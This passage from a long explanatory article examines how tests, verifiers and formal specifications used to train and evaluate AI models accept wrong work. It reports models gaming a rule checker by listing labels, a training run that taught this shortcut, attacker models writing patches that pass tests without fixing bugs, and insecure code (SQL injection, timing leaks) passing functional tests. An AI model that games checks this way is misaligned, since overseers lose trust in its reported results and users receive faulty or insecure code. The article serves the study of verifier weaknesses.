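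The problem is probably less serious for the tasks Liu and colleagues used. Richter and Papadakis found that on about 3% of HumanEval tasks and 11% of MBPP tasks, a model kept producing programs that behaved alike and failed the tests. A model can also misread a clear description, so these percentages do not measure ambiguity directly.

Dong left out HumanEval task 32 because the task's reference solution failed its own tests on Dong's system. The EvalPlus maintainers had already corrected the task three times.

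The larger suite can miss faults too. If its 764 tests were drawn at random from ordinary use, a program that passed them all could still fail on about 0.4% of inputs, by the rule of three. EvalPlus does not choose its inputs that way, so even this bound does not apply. Koohestani and colleagues built another version, HumanEvalNext, with corrected tasks and better test coverage. Ten open models scored on average 31.2% lower on it than on HumanEval and 19.9% lower than on HumanEval+. Because the researchers also made the tasks harder, the results do not show how many faulty programs HumanEval+ had accepted.

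Researchers still use these test suites. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) scores every program on HumanEval+, and *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) uses the EvalPlus tests as a hidden second check on programs that pass the public ones. Researchers also still use the smaller original test suites, including for training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) computes its reward from MBPP's three tests per problem.

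## Which requirements do tests, rules and formal specifications leave out?

HumanEval+ has about eighty times as many tests as HumanEval, but apart from the time limit, all of them check the same thing: whether the program's output matches the reference solution's. A fault that leaves the output unchanged passes every one of them. Take this function, which counts the lines in a text file:

```
import os

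def count_lines(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        n = len(f.readlines())
    os.remove(path)
    return n
```

Suppose a function returns the correct count for a file and then deletes the file. Each test creates a new file, calls the function and compares the result with the expected count. The fraction f of inputs on which such a test fails is 0, so the probability of passing n tests, (1 − f)^n, is 1 however large n is. Adding a check that the file still exists afterwards would make the first test fail.

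If a test suite checks the right property on too few inputs, adding inputs can fix it. Catching the deleted file takes a new kind of check, because no test checks that the file survives. Some faults require both a new input and a new check. If the function deleted only empty files, a tester would have to try an empty file and also check that it still existed afterward. A suite can also expose an unchecked requirement by luck. For example, a test that called the function twice on the same file would crash on the second call.

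*SWE-ABS* (2026) makes a similar distinction for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems reported in open-source software. It separates coverage gaps, where the tests never run the code that a fix affects, from semantic blind spots, where behaviour that only looks right passes the tests. To address the blind spots, it generates plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them.

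### Side effects in AppWorld and WorkArena

A correct run of a task makes the requested change and leaves everything else alone. Computer scientists call the first requirement the postcondition and the second the frame condition. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests whether two benchmarks enforce the frame condition. In AppWorld, models operate simulated everyday apps, such as a payment service and a music player. In WorkArena, they fill in forms and order items on ServiceNow, a business software platform.

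The method adapts mutation testing, but it changes a correct run instead of a program:

1. Take the benchmark's own solution to a task, which its verifier accepts.
2. Edit it by hand, for example by leaving out a step, changing a value or adding something nobody requested.
3. Execute the edited run from a fresh start, through the benchmark's normal actions.
4. Inspect the saved data to see whether the edit had the intended bad effect, then let the verifier grade the run.

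The inspection matters because some edits are harmless. For example, repeating a request to like a song made no further change to AppWorld's records.

AppWorld's verifier rejected all 168 runs with missing or incorrect work, and WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93. In the other nine, the omitted field already contained the requested value by default, so the result was correct.

The tests were worse at catching unrequested changes. For AppWorld, Abrich repeated the last step that changed data in 48 tasks, three from each of 16 templates. Tasks from the same template differ only in details such as names and amounts. The repetition added no recorded change in 11 templates. It did in the other five, and the tests for two of those five accepted the result, so six of the 48 edited runs were confirmed false positives.

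In one of the two templates, the model must request money from each coworker who has not paid for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests, and the edited run sends four, asking one coworker twice. AppWorld's tests check that earlier requests are unchanged. They also match each new request to an expected share by recipient, which merges the duplicate with the original, and no test counts the requests. In the other template, the edited run adds the same song to a queue twice. The tests don't detect this because they compare sets of songs, which ignore repeats.

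The duplicate request passed in all three versions of the dinner task, which had different diners and amounts but used the same checks. Across the audit, Abrich compared 109 groups of runs that shared a template and a type of edit, and in 107 of them every run got the same verdict. A verifier error that depends on the task or the output in this way, and so recurs whenever the same case appears, is a systematic error. Because the errors repeat across versions, the six false positives amount to two independent findings.

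WorkArena's developers anticipated unrequested changes. A script in their form pages, with the comment "Ensure that only the expected fields are changed", sets a flag when a model edits any other field. But the flag exists only in the page, so it is lost when submitting the form loads a new page. When the verifier ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. These runs covered 12 fields on two types of form. Another 48 planned comparisons produced no usable result.

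Running the verifier after every field entry let it catch an extra field filled in first and an extra drop-down menu filled in last. But it still gave full reward to all eight runs that ended with an extra text field or a link to another record. Abrich's likely explanation is that browsers report a change to such a field only when the user leaves it. In these runs, that happens when the submit button is clicked, just before the new page erases the flag.

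Small repairs closed both loopholes. A check on the number of new records rejected all six AppWorld duplicates and accepted the six correct runs. With WorkArena's flag stored outside the page, the test rejected all 12 edited runs and no correct ones. But each repair covers only the change its author had in mind. The repaired tests still accepted an older run of the song-queue task in which the agent had also started the music.

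At least three published reinforcement learning methods train on a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner template and compute their rewards from the test verdicts. A run with a duplicate request would therefore earn the same reward as a correct run, and training would treat it like the insecure code in Case C above.

The rewards cannot reveal the problem, because they are identical. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in the training setting it models, even a complete record of training gives no advantage in detecting errors that the verifier accepts. Somebody has to examine the outcome, as Abrich did with the saved data.

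The audit does not show how often models would exploit these loopholes. Abrich trained no model and designed the edits after searching the verifiers' code for weaknesses. Abrich also runs a company that develops tools for checking the effects of automated actions. In baseline runs that AppWorld's developers released in 2024, agents made a payment request in 249 runs and repeated it in 29 of them. All 29 runs failed, so the repetition never led to an undeserved pass. Those runs came from other templates, and in nine of them the failed tests included a count of new requests.

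### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

A verifier can also check an answer without checking whether the model did the kind of work the task calls for. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

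The same rule can be written in many ways, so the usual checker applies the submitted rule to the trains in the task and checks whether it gives the right labels, rather than comparing its wording with a stored answer. A model can also pass this check by listing the labels ("train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" and so on), which doesn't explain them. Some outputs did this openly. In one case, GPT-5 wrote something that looked like a rule but named individual cars, so that a train was eastbound if it had car0_1 or another car on a long list.

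The researchers detected such lists by running a second check on each output, which renames every train and car but keeps their properties. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names does not. They counted an output as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

The table shows the results on the 250 hardest tasks. The last column is the sum of the previous two and approximates the score each model would have received from the label check alone.

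| Model | Passed both checks | Passed only the label check | Total passing the label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 (32 billion parameters) | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 2% | 0% | 2% |

GPT-5 nano would have scored far higher than GPT-5 on the label check, although it found a rule that survived renaming in only 3% of tasks. Shortcuts were much rarer on easy tasks. Helff and colleagues suggest that models resort to listing when finding the rule becomes too hard.

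They attribute the behaviour to RLVR because the models they classify as trained without it took no shortcuts. This comparison is weakened because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two Olmo 3 models that did go through RLVR also took no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, took 13 shortcuts across 1,000 tasks.

Helff and colleagues found more direct evidence in a training experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the label check and the other with the check that uses renamed objects. Training was otherwise identical, and they scored each model on both checks throughout. For the model rewarded with the label check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and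 by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, on a scale with a maximum of 10. For the other model, the gap stayed near zero. This was one pair of runs, with a fairly small model and one type of puzzle, but it shows that a reward with this omission can teach a model the shortcut.

The case also complicates the distinction between missing inputs and missing requirements. New inputs can sometimes enforce a requirement, such as giving a general rule, provided the model cannot tailor its answer to them. Testing the rule on trains that the model had not seen would do this, and renaming is an easy way to produce such trains. Adding more labelled trains to the task would not help, because the model could list those as well.

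However, renaming catches only answers that list names. A model could instead describe each eastbound train by the colour and length of every car, and join the descriptions with "or". This answer would pass both checks without stating a general rule, as long as no westbound train matched any of the descriptions.

### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof can remove the problem of missing inputs, because it covers every input. Somebody could prove that the line-counting function returns the right number for every possible file. The proof would be valid even though the function deletes the file, unless the formal specification also required the function to keep the file.

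Mathematical proofs depend on their specifications in the same way. To build a benchmark for Lean, people or models translate each problem from ordinary language into a formal statement. A model then writes a proof of that statement. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, cannot detect a bad translation.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, used automatic checkers to search five widely used Lean benchmarks for such defects. They report 4,833 findings, 398 of which come with a mechanical proof of the defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These numbers are not error rates, because the audit covered 13 overlapping versions of the benchmarks, so one problem can count several times, and most findings are only warnings, for example that a division has no condition ruling out zero. More than half of the 398 proven defects came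 from one benchmark, ProverBench.

One defect in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, made a difficult theorem trivial. The original problem concerns an infinite word made of the letters a and b that repeats with a minimal period N, which means that no shorter shift leaves the word unchanged. The Lean version required that no number below N be a period, but this included zero, and shifting a word by zero places always leaves it unchanged. No word can satisfy that condition, and any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions. A model could therefore prove the theorem in a few steps without learning anything about words, and could have proved the opposite conclusion just as easily. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the error.

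Translation errors can also make a true claim false. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 equals 0. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark compares the set of numbers a² + 1 with the set b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The first set should lie inside the second. For example, a = 1 gives 2 in the first set, and b = 1 should give 1 − 4 + 5 = 2 in the second. In the Lean version, however, 1 − 4 becomes 0, so b = 1 gives 5. No other b gives 2 either, so the statement is false and a verifier would rightly reject every attempted proof.

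Defects therefore lower some scores and raise others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 flawed statements that had been impossible to prove. Two models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Statements that omit part of a problem raise scores instead. A widely used version of one Olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality but leaves out the second half of the task, determining when the two sides are equal.

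Researchers can search for vacuous statements automatically. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, probably because the assumptions contradict each other. A theorem about Fresnel integrals prompted the check. Its Lean version seemed faithful when translated back into ordinary language, but a review of the proof found contradictory assumptions.

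Such a check does not show that a statement is the intended one. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which uses Lean to prove properties of simple games, planted several kinds of error in its theorems and models. An audit of the statements flagged all six vacuous theorems, which Lean's kernel accepts. Neither the audit nor the kernel detected theorems that referred to the wrong goal or models that had the wrong rules for the game.

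### Speed, maintainability and existing features

Rewards for code often leave out other qualities that programmers care about, including security and speed. According to *RLPF* (2026), most training signals for code measure only correctness. A time limit rejects very slow programs but gives no extra credit to fast ones. Speed is also hard to measure reliably. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) cites an earlier study in which timing identical code on small tests produced an apparent 1.91x speedup.

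Maintainability, or how easily people can later understand and change code, is harder still to test. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) notes that a fix can pass its tests and still add needless complexity or duplicate existing logic. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review fixes written by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimates that they would reject about half of the fixes that passed the tests. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

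Not all of those rejections concern unchecked requirements. daily.dev's summary of the study lists poor code quality and damage to unrelated code among the reasons, but also failures of the core function, which better tests of the same kind might have caught.

Tests often check for only some of the damage a change can do to existing features. Epoch AI explains that SWE-bench runs one set of tests for the requested fix and another for behaviour that worked before and should still work. The second set covers only features that already had tests.

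### When the task description is incomplete

Some requirements are missing before anyone writes a checker, because the people who set the task have not fully worked out or stated what they want. Even a verifier that follows the task description perfectly will not enforce a requirement that the description leaves out.

This reply does not hold for the label check, because the train task explicitly required a rule. It also does not hold for WorkArena's verifier, whose developers had written down that other fields should not change. The dinner task is less explicit, but few people would read a request to collect each coworker's share as permission to charge somebody twice. AppWorld's own guide for task authors also recommends counting new records.

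The reply is more convincing for the agent that started the music while adding songs to the queue. Some users would want the music to start and others would not, so a test that forbade it might reject acceptable work. Many of the maintainers' objections to AI-written fixes probably fall between the two cases, since a project's standards for readable code may be clear to its maintainers but missing from the problem report.

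A description can also be wrong. One ProverBench problem gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)^n, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the formula has x and u swapped. Correcting this gives x = 1 and y = 4, which makes both sides 16. A faithful Lean translation would preserve the error, and only someone who checked the mathematics would find it.

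## Why do functional tests pass insecure code?

A functional test runs a program on an ordinary input and compares the result with the expected one. Security requirements rarely fit that form because they forbid certain events, such as a stranger reading a customer's records, for every possible input. Attackers look for inputs that no ordinary user would type, and functional tests seldom include them.

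A low failure rate is also less reassuring when someone is trying to cause the failure. A program that fails on only one 32-bit integer, like the one described earlier, would hardly ever fail in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds that integer can make the program fail every time. Security therefore depends on whether a bad input exists and how hard it is to find.

### Two ways to query a database

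The order-lookup function described earlier can search the shop's database in two ways. One joins the customer's name to the text of the database command:

```
db.execute("SELECT MAX(date) FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
```

The other puts a placeholder in the command and passes the name separately, as a parameter:

```
db.execute("SELECT MAX(date) FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", [name])
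```

Both versions return the same date for a customer called Smith, but they behave differently if the name contains a quotation mark. When the program joins the texts, the mark ends the name early and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command, which lets an attacker read other people's records. When the program uses a parameter, the database treats the mark as part of the name.

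Programmers call the attack SQL injection, after the language of the command. A functional test can expose the weakness by luck if it includes a customer called O'Brien, because the apostrophe in her name acts as a quotation mark and would make the joined command fail. But suppose the shop looks customers up by a number that arrives as text from a web form. Genuine customer numbers contain only digits, so the two versions give the same result on every valid input, and no number of functional tests can distinguish them. Both earn full reward, as in Case C above.

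A security test could send malicious input where the program expects a number and check that nobody else's data comes back. Because such tests take a lot of work to write for each task, Yao, Wang and colleagues use a static analyser instead in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025). It follows user input through a program and flags the program if the input can reach a database command without a safeguard.

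### Attacks that do not change the output

Vulnerable code can produce the expected output even when given a hostile input. *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs that open a file chosen by the user and should refuse files outside a permitted folder. Given a forbidden path, both return Python's "no value" marker and finish without an error, so a test that compares outputs would accept both. The record of each run shows that the secure program rejected the path at once, while the vulnerable one tried to open the file and happened to fail.

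Some leaks do not even need a forbidden action. Suppose a website gives each user a secret code of 16 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, and checks submitted codes with this function:

```
def matches(secret, guess):
    if len(secret) != len(guess):
        return False
    for s, g in zip(secret, guess):
        if s != g:
            return False
    return True
```

The function returns the right answer for every pair of codes, so it passes every functional test, and somebody could even prove that its answers are always right. But it stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to reject than one with the wrong first character. An attacker who can measure the difference tries all 16 possibilities for the first character, keeps the slowest and moves on to the second character. This takes at most 16 × 16 = 256 different guesses,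 although the attacker may have to repeat each one many times to average out random delays. Without the timing information, the attacker might have to try all 16^16 possible codes, or about 18 quintillion.

A safe version compares all the characters before returning a result. Python's standard library includes one, `compare_digest`. It returns the same results as the leaky function, so replacing one with the other would not change the outcome of any functional test.

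### Hyperproperties

Even if a tester recorded the running time along with the answer, a single run would not reveal the leak, because the leak is that the time depends on the secret. If the guess is "aaaa" and the secret is "abcd", the function stops at the second character and takes, say, 2 microseconds. If the secret is "wxyz", it stops at the first and takes 1 microsecond. Neither time is wrong in itself, so the tester needs at least two runs to see the difference.

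The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements in *Hyperproperties* (2008). They represent each run of a program by its trace, the sequence of states it goes through. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable traces. A program satisfies it if T ⊆ P, where T is the set of the program's possible traces, so each trace must be acceptable by itself. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable sets of traces. The program satisfies it if T ∈ H, so the verdict depends on all the traces together.

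"The function never deletes a file" is an ordinary property, and a single run that deletes a file refutes it. "The running time does not depend on the secret" is a hyperproperty, and no checker can decide it by judging runs one at a time. Suppose one safe program rejects every wrong guess in exactly 1 microsecond and another always takes exactly 2. A checker that accepts safe programs must accept the runs of both. It must therefore accept the leaky function's two runs above, because each could have come from one of the safe programs.

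Testers can work around this by submitting the same wrong guess against two different secrets and comparing the times. Clarkson and Schneider showed that if some fixed number of runs is always enough to expose a violation, the requirement becomes an ordinary property of that many copies of the program running together. This does not work for every hyperproperty. A limit on the average response time over all possible runs is one exception, because a few slow runs do not determine the average.

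### The newest models

Measuring how often working code is insecure takes both functional and security tests for the same program, because code that does nothing withstands every attack. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) therefore grades function and security separately. It contains 150 scenarios in seven programming languages, each based on software with a known vulnerability and a repair for it. The benchmark makes three tasks from each scenario, 450 in total, by cutting out the vulnerable code as a single function, a whole file or a larger part of the project.

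An AI agent must write the missing code from a description that never mentions security. It can build and run the project but cannot see the tests. Each task typically has about 11 functional tests and 5 security tests. The security tests attack the running program and check whether the attack succeeds.

Six models from 2026 each attempted every task once. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the counts that Wu and colleagues report.

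| Model | Programs that passed the functional tests | Of these, failed the security tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 401 | 290 | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 410 | 297 | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 402 | 303 | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 392 | 296 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 331 | 250 | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 411 | 337 | 82% |

Kimi-K3 passed the functional tests more often than any other model and had the highest share of insecure programs among those that passed.

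In one task, the models had to fill in code that connects a storage device by running a system command built from stored settings. All six solutions passed the 12 functional tests. Four sent the settings to the operating system as separate arguments. The other two joined them into one line of text for a command interpreter, so a setting with the right punctuation could start a second command. This is the same mistake as joining a name to a database command.

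The models did better on some weaknesses than on others. Of the programs that passed the functional tests, 56% failed the security tests in tasks about memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, and 76% failed in tasks about SQL injection. In tasks about revealing private information, only one of about 127 such programs passed the security tests. Wu and colleagues suggest that a careful programmer would check the end of a list anyway, but couldn't tell from the surrounding code which data a reply may contain.

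An agent's own tests can have the same gap. In another task, Kimi-K3 had to write code that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks, found that its code mishandled a corrupt archive, and fixed the problem. None of the checks used an archive designed to attack the server, and the finished code failed all four hidden security tests.

### How far the percentages apply

These percentages measure how often models leave a weakness in place when neither the description nor the functional tests steer them away from it, not how often AI-written code in general is insecure. Wu and colleagues chose scenarios that had a serious vulnerability, and for most of them they favoured large repairs in large projects. They also kept a functional test suite only if both the vulnerable and the repaired software passed it, so the functional tests could not detect the vulnerability.

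Some failures may not be the model's fault, since the descriptions never asked for security. In one task, a server had to fetch files from addresses supplied by users. The repaired version restricts local files to one folder, but the description didn't mention this restriction and none of the six models added it. A model could not have known which folder the security tests would allow. But GPT-5.6-Sol's code gave a stranger the operating system's list of user accounts, which is much harder to defend.

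Wu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with four of the models after adding one sentence that asked for secure code. GPT-5.6-Sol then passed both the functional and the security tests on 46.2% of all tasks, up from 24.7%. The share rose by about 16 percentage points for Qwen3.8-Max and 17 for GLM-5.3, but by only 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The functional pass rates changed by at most about 3 points. So three of the models could write secure code considerably more often than they did by default, but a verifier that ran only the functional tests would have given them nearly the same scores with or without the reminder. Even with it, 47% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs failed the security tests.

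### DualGauge

Patir and colleagues tested a wider range of models on 307 tasks described only in ordinary language. AI models proposed functional and security tests for each task, and people checked and extended them. Each security test specifies one attack and the effect it must not have. A program passes the test if the attack fails, whether it rejects the hostile input, cleans it up or sends it to a safe library function. Because a program's output can be misleading, a language model reads the code and the record of the run to decide whether the attack succeeded.

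Among ten models that wrote Python programs without tools, the share of working programs that failed at least one security test ranged from 62% for GPT-5 to 84% for Codestral, a smaller coding model. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 70%. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it was 48% with GPT-5.4. These shares are calculated from the pass rates that Patir and colleagues report for the functional tests alone and for the functional and security tests together.

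Passing the functional tests was very weak evidence that a program was secure. Of all GPT-5's Python programs, 34.5% passed the security tests, compared with 38% of those that passed the functional tests. For Codex, the figures were 51% and 52%. The comparison is rough, since some broken programs withstand an attack only because they do nothing.

Many insecure programs contained a defence that did not stop the attack. In a small sample of failures to control hostile input, nine out of ten involved such a defence. One program tried to keep users inside a permitted folder by joining the folder's name to the path they supplied. The Python function it used drops the folder's name if the supplied path starts at the top of the file system, so the program listed the contents of a different folder. A functional test with an ordinary file name would have passed.

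The judging model's verdicts mostly matched those of human reviewers, but agreement was weakest for injection attacks, where the reviewers had labelled only five or six cases of each kind. The model flagged secure behaviour as insecure slightly more often than it missed an attack, so the true failure rates may be a little lower.

### BaxBench and earlier results

*BaxBench* (2025) tested models on writing backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. Its 392 tasks combined 28 scenarios with 14 software frameworks, and security experts wrote attacks to run against the resulting programs. In early 2025, about half of the programs that passed the functional tests were vulnerable to at least one attack. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote code that was both correct and secure on 35% of the tasks.

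A small rerun in October 2026 gave a lower share of exploitable programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) used the same 28 scenarios with a single framework and no reminder about security. Attacks succeeded against 9 of the 26 working programs (35%). In two further runs with a coding agent, they succeeded against 7 of 23 and 6 of 24. This is weak evidence that newer models write more secure code, because each run had few programs and only one framework.

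BaxBench's attacks also miss some vulnerabilities. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) automatically generated new security tests for the same 28 scenarios. In 11 scenarios, the new tests covered the same weakness as the experts' attacks but more thoroughly, for example with more attack variants. In another six, they covered additional types of weakness. A manual review found only one of the 71 tests unsound. BaxBench therefore probably underestimates the share of insecure programs in its own scenarios.

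The problem is older than RLVR. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues examined code that GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant, wrote for 89 scenarios with a security risk. About 40% of it was vulnerable. They did not test whether the code worked, so their figure is not a share of working programs like those above. The 40% in 2021 and the more than 70% in 2026 also can't be compared to judge whether models have become less secure, because the tasks, attacks and amount of code differ so much.

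### Does training on functional tests make code less secure?

All these studies evaluate finished models. They show that functional tests don't reward security, but training a policy on those tests won't necessarily make its code less secure. Training reinforces whichever kind of code passes more often, secure or insecure.

Training on functional tests could favour either secure or insecure code, depending on which names the tests include. Suppose the policy writes eight versions of the order-lookup function, four secure and four insecure. One secure version has an overly strict check that rejects a valid name with an accent, so it fails a functional test. The other seven pass, and each gets an advantage of about +0.38, while the failed version gets about −2.65. The advantages add up to −1.51 for the secure versions and +1.51 for the insecure ones, so this update favours insecure code. If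 the tests had included O'Brien instead of the accented name, and the four insecure versions had crashed because they join the name to the command, each secure version would have had an advantage of +1 and each insecure one −1.

Wu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the current emphasis on training agents to pass tests may explain why agents secure code mainly as a side effect of writing it well. Testing this would require training one model on functional tests alone and running the same security tests before and after. None of the three benchmark studies did this, and published measurements of this kind seem rare.

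Patir and colleagues came somewhat closer by comparing models with and without instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning did not consistently improve the models' ability to write code that is both correct and secure. But it differs from rewarding a model for passing tests, and some of the untuned models produced no usable programs to compare. Comparing different companies' finished models would not isolate the effect of test-based rewards either, because those models also differ in size, training data and other stages of training.

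## How often do the checkers used in training accept wrong work?

Published error rates for checkers run from below 1% to above 50%, partly because researchers divide by different totals. They report three different shares:

- the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong solution
- the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept (the false positive rate)
- the share of accepted solutions that are wrong

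All three can differ widely even when they describe the same tests. Suppose a test suite accepts 10% of wrong solutions and a policy makes eight wrong attempts at a task. If the attempts pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. Counting the tasks where at least one wrong attempt passes would therefore give 57% for a verifier with a false positive rate of 10%, and more attempts would raise that figure.

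The share of accepted solutions that are wrong depends on how good the policy is. If the policy solves a share s of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct solution and a share a of the wrong ones, then

share of accepted solutions that are right = s / (s + a(1 − s))

The table applies this to 1,000 attempts with a = 10%.

| Attempts the policy solves | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are right |
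|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 71% |
| 5% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 9% |

The verifier is equally good in every row, but on the hardest tasks most of what it accepts is wrong because there are so many wrong attempts. GRPO also reinforces these rare passes most strongly.

This assumes that the false positive rate is the same for every policy and task, but it can vary a lot, as it did between InCoder and GPT-4 on HumanEval's original tests.

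### Wrong fixes in a training set

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks like those in SWE-bench. In each task, a model reads a problem report and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), which hidden tests grade.

The researchers looked for false positives in 512 tasks that they had already screened for tests that reject correct fixes. A 9-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then judged every distinct patch that passed the tests, without seeing the tests or the reference fix. A patch counted as a false positive only if both models called it wrong and a script confirmed that it had broken something. The script had to give the same output with the original code and the reference fix, but a different one with the patch.

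Of the 1,854 passing patches, 26.1% were false positives, spread over 224 (52%) of the 432 tasks that had a passing patch. The audit does not report the share of wrong attempts that passed. About half of the model's attempts passed, so if every rejected attempt was wrong, the tests accepted roughly 21% of the wrong ones.

The 26.1% could be too low, because the script detects only damage to existing behaviour and misses incomplete fixes, and because another 37.3% of the passing patches were neither confirmed as wrong nor judged correct by both models. It could also be too high, because when two of the researchers each checked 15 of the false positives by hand, one agreed that only 10 were wrong and the other that only 12 were.

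Wrong patches that pass the tests often break existing behaviour. One patch for pandas, a data analysis library, passed every test but ignored an option called `into`. Of the patches that *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found to be certainly wrong, it attributes 36.4% to faulty changes beyond the requested fix.

The SWE-ABS project, described earlier, ran its new, stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the tests rejected 2,184 (20%). Like the 26.1%, this is a share of accepted patches, but some of the rejections may be mistakes. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS researchers had found that new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required particular details of the reference fix, and had revised or removed those tests.

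### Tasks that an attacker can pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many tasks accept a deliberately wrong patch. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each task's problem report, tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, then proposed up to three patches intended to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran 127 of these patches on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 25 passed, on 14 tasks.

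On three of those 14 tasks, however, the attacker had written the reference fix or a trivially different version. For the other 11, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote scripts that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. On each of the 11, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix. Rajan therefore puts the rate at 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. Rajan counted all 14 in an earlier version of the paper, and Gupta and Joshi still quote the resulting 28.5% in their survey.

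Some patches were plainly written for the tests. One patch for the web framework Django set encryption options only for the exact file names in the test. But different behaviour is not always wrong, and only four of the 49 tasks showed the difference on an input that the problem report described.

The rate also depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same instructions, succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%. The difference appeared on an input from the problem report in 21.8% of tasks. The tests were the same throughout, so 22.4% measures Claude Sonnet 4's ability to exploit them and is not a fixed property of the benchmark.

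Rajan also attacked 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection used for training, and 16 gave a usable result. A patch passed on four of them, but two of those patches may have been correct fixes, so between two and four wrong patches passed. These samples are small. The SWE-bench tasks were the first 50 in the dataset, not a random selection, minus one whose reference fix did not work in Rajan's setup. They came from two of the dataset's 12 software projects.

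### Do weak tests raise ordinary scores?

If a task accepts wrong patches, models might pass it more often even without cheating. Rajan checked this in the published results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench. Among tasks people had rated equally difficult, the submissions passed the 14 originally flagged tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than the others, and 123 of the 134 submissions had a higher pass rate on the flagged tasks.

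The submissions all attempted the same 49 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the 14 flagged tasks happened to be easy, nearly every submission would show the gap. To check this, Rajan drew random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty ratings, and about 8% of these sets had a gap at least as large. For the 11 confirmed tasks, the gap shrank to 7.6 points, and a quarter of the random sets matched it.

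The 28 tasks from Claude Sonnet 5.5's first run had a much larger gap, 28.6 points, which random sets almost never reached. Most of this gap seems to arise because an attacker can exploit only tasks on which it can get some patch to pass, and other models also find those tasks easier. When the random sets contained equally many such tasks, 9% of them matched the gap. For tasks that the attacker exploited in at least two of its three runs, only 1.4% of the random sets matched the gap. This suggests that weak tests raise scores somewhat, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 49 tasks.

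### Wrong patches that models learned from

An attack shows that a wrong patch could pass, but Rajan also examined patches that had already passed and been used in training. The model SWE-agent-LM-32B trained by imitating 5,016 recorded runs from SWE-smith, a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working software. The set included only runs whose patches passed the tests. Although this was not reinforcement learning, the tests still determined which patches the model learned from. R2E-Gym has a similar set of recorded runs.

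Rajan took one patch per task that was not identical to the reference fix and ran the two side by side. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed every difference in behavior that appeared on an input from the problem report and judged whether it made the patch wrong.

| Patches | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the reference fix | 873 | 485 |
| Behaved differently on an input from the problem report | 169 (19.4%) | 81 (16.7%) |
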